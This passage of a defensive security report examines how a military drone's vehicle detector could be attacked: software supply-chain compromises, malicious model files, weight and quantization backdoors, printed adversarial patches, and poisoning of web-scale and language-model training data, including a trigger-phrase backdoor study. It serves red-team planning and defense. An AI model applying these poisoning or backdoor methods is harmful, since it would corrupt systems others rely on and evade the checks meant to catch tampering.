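One victim was Mercor, an AI recruiting company. A group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data and put them up for auction. Copying a supplier's files doesn't change what a model learns, so *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* uses "compromise" too broadly when it argues that the theft of people's identities and work extended the compromise into the AI training pipeline. But a military intelligence service could use stolen identity records like these to find the people who label drone footage, then recruit or impersonate them.

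In May 2026, another attack put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, an index for JavaScript, and of two packages on PyPI, according to a security post by LiteLLM, which was not affected. One of the two was mistralai, the package for using models from the French developer Mistral. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded that package.

The malware in the torchtriton and LiteLLM cases stole information but is not known to have changed any model's behavior. Such theft matters to the drone team because stolen passwords and keys could open the contractor's database or model store. An intruder could also use a malicious package to change a model directly. Smith and Ingram give the example of a compromised library that adds noise to images.

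These cases are probably a poor guide to how a state would attack a single detector. A malicious package on a public index reaches thousands of users, and one of them is likely to notice it within hours or days. A state that wanted to alter one model would have good reason to prefer a less noticeable method, such as using one engineer's password, and the public might never learn of the attack.

### Build systems

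The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, went through a build system, the set of automated steps that turns source code into a finished release. According to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the attack began on May 27, when somebody published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody canceled the master key.

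On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a login token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token gave full control of all that code. GitHub issues such tokens after a user has passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could use this one without passing that check. The attacker then ran the company's own automation to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

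The attacker then had to make the release process fetch a malicious copy of the code. They first proposed the change in the normal way but couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases usually also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang adds that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway.

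The malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on October 21 at about 11:40 UTC. The company had it frozen on PyPI in under two hours and removed the packaged images in under three. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the packages.

A contractor's build system might combine the detector's weights with the drone's other software into the package sent to the aircraft. An intruder in that system could replace the weights after the contractor had finished testing them. The failures at LiteLLM, a forgotten key and a rule relaxed under time pressure, were ordinary, and a contractor rushing out updates in wartime could easily repeat both.

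Researchers had already demonstrated a similar weakness in TensorFlow, another widely used machine-learning package. Smith and Ingram describe mistakes in its build system's setup that would have let an attacker create malicious releases. TensorFlow's developers have since dealt with many of the problems.

### Model files and registries

A model file needs to hold little more than numbers, but many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can also store instructions. The computer runs those instructions when somebody loads the file, so an engineer who downloads a model just to try it out may give an intruder control of the computer and access to everything the engineer can reach.

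The best-known examples come from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Smith and Ingram write that researchers found more than 100 malicious models there in early 2024. The security company JFrog had published a similar count, but the details in its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* are less alarming. JFrog says that its count of about 100 covers only models with real, harmful contents, but also that most of the "malicious" contents it saw were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to show that code would run, for instance by opening the calculator. These statements are hard to reconcile. A news article reposted as Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* implies that only ten of the models were truly malicious.

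When a user loaded one model, it opened a connection through which somebody elsewhere could control the machine. The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, and the page for a closely related model told people not to download it, so JFrog suspected that the models' creators were researchers or AI practitioners. But users reported another model from the related model's account as dangerous, apparently because it had affected them. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. The model may have been reckless research and is not good evidence of a hostile campaign.

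In early 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models that opened such connections and that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. The model files were compressed in an unusual way and were broken at a point after the harmful instructions. Python carries out instructions as it reads them, so the harmful ones would run before it reached the error. The scanner failed to flag dangerous instructions in a broken file. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a new method. It reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner.

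The two episodes show that harmful files can get past a registry's checks, even if researchers made most of those files. How often enemies try this is still unknown from these cases. A contractor who starts from a public model should first load it on an isolated machine, as Smith and Ingram recommend.

Intruders can also attack the registry itself. Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors to store model data safely, and it offers a service that converts older files to that format. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* summarizes a demonstration by the company HiddenLayer that an attacker could take over the conversion service. The attacker could then tamper with models users submitted and propose malicious changes to any other model on the site.

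An attacker could use stolen credentials to replace an organization's model under its real name, if the credentials allowed changes. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 accounts, some belonging to Google, Meta and Microsoft.

A safer file format also doesn't reveal harmful changes to the weights. Smith and Ingram cite research in which simple changes to the weights of a face-recognition system made it fail only for particular people. An intruder might similarly change the drone's model so that it missed one type of launcher but still found everything else. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, sensibly advises scanning every model before deployment in case somebody has altered it in storage, but the scanners he recommends look for suspicious code, which altered weights don't contain.

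Older file formats also remain a problem. Keras, a package for building models, has a safe mode that blocks code hidden in a model file. Smith and Ingram explain that Keras could still load the old, vulnerable code when a file came from an earlier version, so updating the software didn't fully fix the flaw.

### Onboard computers and hardware

A detector trained on large servers often has to shrink before it will run on a drone. One way to shrink it is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, for example as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. In a simple version,

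$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

where $w$ is the original weight, $s$ the step size, $q$ the whole number in the file and $\hat{w}$ the weight the drone actually uses. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.0149 becomes 0.01, while a weight of 0.0151 becomes 0.02. Two nearly identical weights now differ by a factor of two.

The rounding errors usually go in both directions and do little harm. But an attacker who controls the original weights can set many just above or below a rounding threshold, so that the errors together produce a backdoor. The model behaves normally on the contractor's servers, and the backdoor appears only after conversion. Smith and Ingram cite studies that did this with language models and object detectors. These are laboratory demonstrations, but they give the drone team a good reason to test the converted model on the drone's own computer. An intruder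 at the conversion step wouldn't need this technique and could simply swap the file.

An intruder who gets into the software around a running model can do harm without changing its weights. Smith and Ingram mention flooding a system with false positives. If a drone reports forty tanks in an empty field, its operators will soon ignore it, and may still ignore it when a real tank appears.

Most attacks on hardware require physical access or a place in the supply chain. Smith and Ingram describe hidden circuits in a processor that could corrupt a model or plant a backdoor. They also cite an attack in which researchers with physical access to a graphics processor recovered an entire model by reading the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. An enemy might try something similar on a captured drone. Their survey includes no example of anyone doing this outside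 research.

### What tests of military systems have found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and controlled it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

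Those findings are now eight years old, and the weaknesses were already familiar. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had tested more than 40 systems for its 2014 report. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists weak passwords, outdated software and unnecessary network services among the problems. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports some progress by fiscal 2018, when red teams found military networks harder to breach. DOT&E still estimated that defenses were not improving faster than adversaries' capabilities.

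The office also sponsors cyber assessments of fielded systems and networks during major exercises, according to a program description on HigherGov. Its latest annual report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the year in which the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to drop functions that the law didn't require and to cut civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes this order, which was issued in May 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports GAO's concern that weapons may now reach troops faster than the office can test them. If future reports list fewer weaknesses, the reason may be that the office has fewer staff to look for them.

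None of these findings is specifically about AI. But a weak administrator password would expose a model file along with everything else on the machine, so systems with AI can reasonably be expected to have the same problems. The National Academies make this argument for the Air Force. Their chapter calls cyber access to the data, model, software or output the most likely source of risk, and says that traditional threats "frequently dominate" the new ones. The committee based this on judgment rather than a count of incidents.

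The chapter is also inconsistent about how well the Air Force's usual protections work. It finds that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against them, yet it expects intruders to keep getting past them to reach AI components. An intruder who can change a model's weights can probably also copy them and compute gradients. A planner therefore needs to assume the same level of network security when judging adversarial patterns as when judging intrusion.

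There appears to be no public case of anyone using an intrusion to alter a fielded military model or poison a military training set. Testers have broken into weapon systems, and researchers who already had access to models have changed what they do. No public test seems to have covered the whole attack, from the break-in to a model error such as a missed tank, so outsiders cannot say how long it would take or how often defenders would catch it partway through.

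### What segregated networks and signed files prevent

A segregated network has no direct connection to less trusted networks. It would have stopped much of the harm in the package attacks, because the malware had to send its stolen data to a server on the internet. It also keeps an outsider with a stolen password from logging in remotely.

A contractor working on a segregated network has to bring in packages, public models and labels, and an attacker can hide malicious changes in any of them. An altered weight or a false label does damage without a connection back to the attacker. Staff inside the network can also make such changes. Because the model eventually has to leave the network to be loaded onto the aircraft, an intruder might reach it at a maintenance base.

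Segregation also slows retraining, and every shortcut that speeds it up gives an intruder a path. The National Academies recommend separating training and test data from operational networks, partly so that an intrusion in one doesn't spread to the other, but acknowledge that this conflicts with quickly retraining models on data from the field.

For systems that need network connections, the National Academies favor zero trust, which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and its right to each resource, even inside the network. At the time, the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its office and administrative systems, and the National Academies urged the Air Force to extend it to all its AI. Zero trust would make a stolen password less useful, but it can do little to stop a labeler who misuses authorized access to change labels. The chapter also acknowledges that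 zero trust may not cover some sensors and open data.

The US government's main advice on protecting AI data is *AI Data Security*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued with foreign partners in May 2025. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defense contractors and owners of national security systems to review the guidance. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it covers the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data and data drift, and sets out ten steps.

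The first step summarized in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025) is to use reliable sources and record where data came from in a cryptographically signed database. The second is to verify that the data stay intact. If the contractor followed both steps, an intruder who relabeled a thousand tanks after the record was complete would create a mismatch between the data and the record. There would be no mismatch if the intruder had entered the false labels through a labeler's account from the start, because the record would already contain them.

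The contractor can sign a model file in a similar way, using a secret key to compute a signature that the drone checks with a matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed since the file was signed. This protects well against someone who swaps the model in storage or on its way to the aircraft, provided the drone does not load a file that fails. A checksum, a short number computed from the file without a secret key, is weaker because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace a checksum stored beside it.

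A signature can't show that the model was sound when the contractor signed it. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its packaged images, but in October its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The company has since replaced its signing key and then stopped relying on a stored key, but an attacker who controls the release process may still be able to get a bad file signed.

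Quantization changes the model file, so the signature on the original can't be used to check the converted version. Somebody has to sign the converted model as well, preferably after testing it. The drone should also reject old versions, or an intruder could reinstall a properly signed model with a known weakness. Signing doesn't hide a file's contents, so it won't stop an enemy from reading the weights off a captured drone.

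## How well adversarial inputs work in the field

An enemy who can't get into a contractor's network can still print an adversarial pattern on a panel and fix it to the roof of a tank. Few public studies have examined whether such a panel would work in military use. One is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), written for the Department of Defense by RAND, a US research organization. It concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the department than academic research implies.

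In the study's scenario, US forces are looking for a valuable enemy asset, using AI that reads camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. There is far too much data for people to go through, so they review only what the AI flags. The enemy could hide the asset or overwhelm the reviewers with decoys. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, because their time and resources were limited and their sponsor preferred it. They also excluded attacks that alter data inside US systems, since those require a cyberattack.

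### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker benefits from inside knowledge. They trained a small model on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object. The model labeled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They altered pictures with the Fast Gradient Sign Method. To simulate an attacker who didn't have the model, they trained a substitute, used its gradients to alter pictures, and tested those pictures on the original.

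| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and its architecture, meaning the layout of its layers | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten labels would be right 10 percent of the time, so the model was close to useless in every case. An attacker who stole the weights gained only ten percentage points over one who knew nothing about the model. Taken at face value, this means that secrecy does little to protect a model and that an enemy has little reason to break in and steal one.

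The test was very small, though. The attacker could change every pixel, which is impossible with paint. The Fast Gradient Sign Method also uses the gradient only once, whereas an attacker with the weights could recalculate it after each small change and probably push accuracy below 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's pictures are so alike that the substitute may have turned out much like the original. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to make the two models less similar, accuracy under the black-box attack rose from 18 to 20 percent. They recommend that the department repeat the experiment on models it uses.

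Newer studies of printable patterns suggest that knowledge of the model can matter much more. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) computed a hull patch to hide uncrewed boats from cameras. The patch hid 18 to 29 percent of the boats from models that the attacker knew fully or partly, but only 5 to 8 percent from a model the attacker hadn't seen. With 33 to 37 images per model, 5 to 8 percent is two or three boats. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed patterns for clothing. In digital tests, a pattern optimized on one version of the YOLO detector hid the wearer from that version 67 percent of the time and from a later version 14 percent of the time. A pattern optimized on a different detector hid the wearer from the later version 56 percent of the time, so transfer from one model to another is hard to predict.

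Theft of the detector therefore remains a concern for the drone team. Zhang and colleagues tried to prepare for it by training several models on separate shares of the data and keeping spares in case someone stole the one in use. But each model had only a third of the data and was easier to fool than a single model trained on all of it, with 10 to 12 percent accuracy under the black-box attack instead of 18.

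### The drone trial

For the second experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They used three detectors they had trained on satellite images, aerial photographs of cars and drone footage of a Humvee. Zhang and colleagues report that patches inserted digitally into test images reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because above that height the camera could not resolve the pattern.

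The trial's technical paper is less favorable to the patches. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write that they could not find any frame in 22 video sequences in which a patch worked as intended. This is hard to reconcile with the RAND report. RAND's example of distraction is a Jeep that the detectors marked as two objects instead of one, and perhaps Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues didn't count that as success. The error wouldn't have helped the enemy much, since a reviewer would still get an alert at the right spot.

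However, the trial was a weak test of what a capable enemy could do. The patches worked by attracting false detections to themselves and suppressing detections of nearby objects. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trying to hide a Jeep would attach such a patch to it. They used a Jeep because it was a convenient way to film the patch against many backgrounds.

The patches were also the wrong size. Each pixel in the satellite images covered 30 centimeters of ground, so a patch of 160 by 160 pixels represented a square 48 meters wide. The researchers printed it on a sheet 4 feet (1.2 meters) wide, about one-fortieth of that width. In a digital check, a patch lost its effect when shrunk to 89.5 percent of its designed size. The researchers had trained only one of their patches to tolerate changes of scale.

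In the digital tests, the score that fell to nearly zero was mean average precision, which drops both when a detector misses vehicles and when it reports vehicles that aren't there. For the detector trained on car photographs, the larger patch eliminated almost all correct detections. For the Humvee detector, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles a detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found most of the Humvees, but it also reported many that weren't there. That might be useful to an enemy, but it is deception by decoy, which the RAND study was meant to exclude.

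The 100-foot limit has a simple physical cause. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express it as

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of small colored squares along one side of the pattern, $s$ the width of the printed decal, $g$ the width of ground that one camera pixel covers, and $\rho$ the number of squares that fall across one pixel. A decal 2 meters wide with 256 squares to a side, seen at 5.6 centimeters per pixel, gives a $\rho$ of about 7. The camera blends those squares into one color, and the whole decal is only 36 pixels wide in the image. With the same camera, doubling the height doubles $g$ and halves the decal's width in pixels. A sharper camera or a larger decal has the opposite effect, so 100 feet was the limit for those sheets and that camera, and other equipment would have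 a different one.

Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to surveillance aircraft, which may film from many miles away. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. An enemy could paint a patch that large beside a fixed installation but couldn't put it on a tank.

### The 3.3-second estimate

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a patch that fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames wouldn't hide a moving vehicle from video. The detector would still spot the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average. At 30 frames a second, that is one detection every 3.3 seconds, which software could use to piece together the vehicle's track. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames, would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent.

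This assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as the report says in a note. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. If a patch fools the detector in one frame, it will probably fool it in the next, because the angle, distance and light have hardly changed. When it fails, it will probably keep failing for a while. If the failures come in runs with an average length of $m$ frames, the average time from the start of one run to the start of the next is

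$$T = \frac{m}{f\,(1-p)}$$

where $f$ is the number of frames per second and $p$ the share of frames in which the patch works. With $f = 30$ and $p = 0.99$, runs of a single frame give RAND's 3.3 seconds. Runs of one second give 100 seconds, and runs of ten seconds give nearly 17 minutes. In the extreme case, the patch hides the tank throughout 99 flights and fails throughout the hundredth. The patch still works in 99 percent of frames, but a drone that passes overhead for one minute would almost certainly find the tank if errors were independent, and would miss it 99 times out of 100 if they lasted for a whole flight.

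RAND did not measure the correlation, but results from Shrestha and colleagues suggest it is strong, because success depended heavily on conditions that change slowly during a flight. In their simulations, a decal fooled one model in 29 percent of cases when viewed from almost directly overhead, but never when viewed from more than 60 degrees off vertical. In a small trial, printed decals had almost no effect at six of seven camera positions but noticeably lowered the detector's confidence at the seventh.

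Correlation between frames doesn't always help the enemy, who can't choose where the drone flies. A drone that circles its target will soon reach an angle from which the patch fails, and may then get several seconds of clear detections. These are more useful to tracking software than isolated single-frame detections, which the software may discard as false alarms. RAND may therefore be right that video makes hiding harder, but the 3.3-second figure shouldn't go into a test plan. Anyone who scores a patch on video should record both the percentage of frames in which it hides the vehicle and how long it hides the vehicle without a break.

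### Radar reflectors and altered voices

The radar experiment used synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through vegetation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in these images. They then simulated the echo of a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar pulses straight back to their source. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as a very large object.

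The model's detection score was 57 out of 100 on unaltered images. It fell to 32 with a reflector at the center of each vehicle and stayed at 57 with reflectors scattered at random. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56. The researchers concluded that reflectors were a poor way to hide, because the defender can retrain the model and because a bright spot attracts attention.

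The researchers did not build any reflectors, so the results come from edited images. The score counts a detection only if both the location and the vehicle type are right, so a 25-point drop doesn't show how many vehicles went undetected. Retraining works only after somebody has noticed the reflectors, collected examples and sent out a new model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing countermeasures takes days to weeks once somebody has discovered an attack. They expect that larger reflectors could hide everything in a scene, but did not test this.

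For intercepted signals, the team compared a computed attack with simple tricks. Software that identifies speakers by voice named the right person 82 percent of the time in recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The computed attack, which adds faint noise designed with gradients, reduced this to 70 percent. Making the recording quieter reduced it to 75 percent, and adding ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent. Lowering the sampling rate, the number of times per second that a recording measures the sound, reduced it to 32 percent. Even a 10 percent cut in the rate, which a listener wouldn't notice, made the software considerably less accurate.

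The simple tricks did better, but the comparison was unfair. The computed attack was designed to make transcription software write down the wrong words, and the researchers scored it on speaker identification. They chose it partly because it already had a perfect success rate against transcription when the attacker knew the model. In one example, they recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and got the software to transcribe "continue forward."

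When clips were transmitted by radio, static spoiled the transcription of altered and unaltered clips alike, so the attack was unnecessary as well as unreliable. A defender could spot the simple tricks by comparing recordings with normal ones, but the computed noise was much harder to detect this way. Training on several sampling rates could also remove the most effective trick. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only queries to the model and succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of tests through the air, though such tests usually take place in quiet rooms. They think attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use.

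### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) seems to contradict the 100-foot limit. It reports on printed patches tested on real cars and filmed from about 40 and 60 meters (130 and 200 feet). The roof patches measured about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, roughly the size of the sheets on RAND's Jeep. The detector's confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level.

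The attackers had full knowledge of the model, an old detector called YOLOv3. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean that the detector missed the car. The table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that earlier trial. If so, they are about as old as RAND's, and the two trials' results differ because of the patches, cameras and detectors rather than because attacks have improved.

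Results in the same paper suggest that simulation alone is not a reliable way to choose a pattern. Strips placed on the ground around the car reduced confidence most in digital tests, by 86 percent, but roof patches generally did better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that ground strips are more affected by small errors in placement and changes of viewpoint, while a roof patch moves with the car.

Shrestha and colleagues simulated decal attacks on a model that outlines vehicles and found that the success rate fell steeply with height. A decal succeeded 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 meters, 18 percent at 30 to 40 meters and 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters. The sharpest drop was close to RAND's figure of 100 feet (30 meters), although the match is partly a coincidence of the decal size and camera used.

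The researchers then printed the decals and photographed them on two die-cast model vehicles. At distances equivalent to the simulated heights, none of 21 attempts succeeded. Even with a true success rate of 13.3 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of 21 straight failures, since $(1-0.133)^{21} \approx 0.05$. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1 percent, so the printed decals could have been as effective as the simulated ones. The researchers warn against citing their result as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

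Other recent work was tested in less realistic conditions. For its physical test, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed an 18-centimeter 3D-printed car in front of projected images. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), presented at a military communications conference, computed patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage. It applied them to people's clothes only digitally and left physical tests for future work. With one set of colors, the patterns lowered a detector's score from 0.70 to 0.26. Switching to other colors largely canceled the effect, so dust, mud or faded dye might do the same.

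The strongest evidence that adversarial inputs are a real threat in the field involves small drones at close range. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that automatically follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and flies forward or backward to keep the box the same size. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella and pointed it at the drone. The tracker locked onto a small part of the pattern, so the box shrank. The drone reacted as if the person were moving away and flew closer.

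The researchers tested the umbrellas on three commercial drones without access to the drones' models, flying each drone ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 meters away came within 9 meters, close enough for a net gun, in six flights. A DJI Neo crashed in six flights and a HoverAir in eight, but both normally follow people from only about 2 meters away. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. When the researchers had full knowledge of the model, the best patterns pulled the drone into crashing distance every time, but in those tests an experimenter carried the drone by hand.

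Xie and colleagues designed the attack for distances under 20 meters, and it doesn't hide anybody, so it doesn't contradict RAND's finding about surveillance. But it shows that a printed pattern can defeat a finished product whose model the attacker has never seen, which many laboratory results leave in doubt. An attack drone that steers itself toward a vehicle also has to come close, where its camera can see a pattern in detail.

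### Simple deception compared with computed patterns

RAND's report says that simpler techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial attacks. For cameras, this is a judgment that the drone trial did not test. Hartnett and colleagues write that a patch is of real interest only if it outperforms a print of some other object or texture. They did not test any such print, but their patches did so badly that the comparison hardly mattered.

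Later studies allow a partial comparison between computed patterns and controls. Shrestha and colleagues tested each computed decal against a control of the same size. For detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from the presence of a decal, regardless of its pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random roof patch reduced the detector's score from 56 to 20, and a computed patch reduced it to 6. The computation helped in both studies, but reporting only the final figure would greatly overstate its effect.

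The umbrella tests give a fairer comparison, because Xie and colleagues tested their computed patterns against a sensible simple alternative, a printed photograph of the person the drone was following. On recorded video, the photograph scored 36 percent and the best computed patterns scored 54 percent. Computed patterns without a step that keeps pulling the drone closer scored 34 percent, slightly worse than the photograph. The gap widened when both the person and the place were new, with the computed patterns scoring 34 percent and the photographs 13 percent. So an attacker who knows exactly whom the drone will follow and where gains less from computation than one who doesn't. The only pattern that worked on commercial drones looked like a standing human, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from gradient-based computation.

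Disguising a boat has another advantage over hiding it. The hull patch in *When appearance and motion disagree* sometimes hid a boat from the camera, but it never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. Radar still tracked the hidden boat, and the study assumes that a radar track with no matching camera detection would trigger an alarm. A boat disguised as a fishing vessel would produce a camera detection that matched its radar track. The study treats this kind of physical disguise, which requires carpentry more than mathematics, as the more serious threat.

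The drone team could settle this for its own detector fairly cheaply by filming the same vehicle bare, under a plain panel, under an ordinary camouflage net and under a computed pattern. If the net hides the vehicle as well as the pattern does, the detector has a weakness that the owner should fix, but it isn't specific to adversarial machine learning.

### Whether RAND's conclusion still holds

RAND's conclusion still holds for the case it studied most closely, hiding a vehicle from cameras high overhead. The newer tests give no good evidence that a patch small enough for a vehicle's roof works from hundreds of feet up, and better algorithms can't remove the optical limits that make a patch lose detail with distance. But RAND's summary is worded more confidently than the evidence justifies, because most trials used toy vehicles, old detectors or badly sized patches. Field exercises like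 the ones DARPA plans for SABER could provide better evidence.

The conclusion doesn't extend to drones that work within a few tens of meters of their targets. These have become far more important in war since 2022, and a small one may carry a single camera and no radar. RAND relied on other sensors to catch what one missed, since a printed patch doesn't fool radar. It supported this with reasoning and a case study, but the case study shows that extra sensors help only if the software combines them well. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded the tracking history each time.

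The two exclusions also limit what a planner can conclude. Patches that hid the Jeep poorly were good at producing false detections, at least in digital tests, so the study provides little evidence about the risk from decoys. The attacks in RAND's camera experiments did most of their damage when the researchers inserted them directly into the images. An enemy who broke into the link between the drone's camera and its detector could do the same without having to account for ink, glare or altitude.

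## Attacks on learning that need no break-in

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into an organization's computers or accounts. Testers look for ways to do things the owner hasn't permitted, such as logging in with somebody else's password, but some attacks on AI use only what the owner allows. A contractor lets its software download training pictures and its engineers start from public models, and a headquarters lets its AI assistant read incoming messages. An enemy can attack by supplying the picture, the model or the message, without needing a password. A network can therefore pass its penetration test while the AI on it remains exploitable, which is the best argument against concentrating a red team on intrusion.

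Printed patterns need no break-in either, but distance and viewing angle limit them. An enemy can also attack through training data, public models and text.

### Poisoned public data

Some image datasets are too large to pass around as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and every user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the pictures can change after the list is published. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the attacker's pictures with the original captions.

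In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pictures. That price was for any 40,000 or so pictures, but an attack needs ones with suitable captions. For their test, Carlini and colleagues budgeted $1,000 for domains. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model mistook a chosen picture for the object they intended 60 percent of the time. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used this attack on two of the datasets and found none, but that search is more than three years old.

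Their second method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia published complete copies of itself twice a month, and many developers trained models on them. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert a false passage just before the program reached an article. The passage would stay in the copy even after a volunteer deleted it from the site.

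These methods matter more if an attacker needs only a few poisoned items. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Scientists from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of normal text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

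With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

One person with a few websites could publish 250 documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to plant 0.1 percent of the training text, which for the same text would be about 155,000 documents.

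The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do this to a finished product. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and in a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits them with showing that it does, but they call the question open in their own paper. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an older experiment in which backdoors survived such training for three of four attack goals, but the attacker had poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, more than 600 times the share in the largest models of the 2025 experiment.

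The figure of 250 doesn't apply to a tank detector, which learns from labeled pictures, but the drone's enemy could try something similar. Suppose the enemy paints a yellow square on the roofs of its trucks. The contractor's labelers correctly mark them as trucks. If the contractor retrains on that footage, the detector may learn that a yellow square means a truck, and the enemy can then paint the square on a tank. Unlike dressing up trucks as tanks, this doesn't depend on the labelers making a mistake.

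A penetration test would find nothing wrong in either case, because the contractor's own software requested the web pictures and the drone filmed trucks that were there. A test specific to machine learning would add a known number of marked examples to the data entering a test copy of the system. The red team could then see whether the contractor's filters remove them and, if not, how many it takes to change the retrained detector.

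### Backdoors inherited from public models

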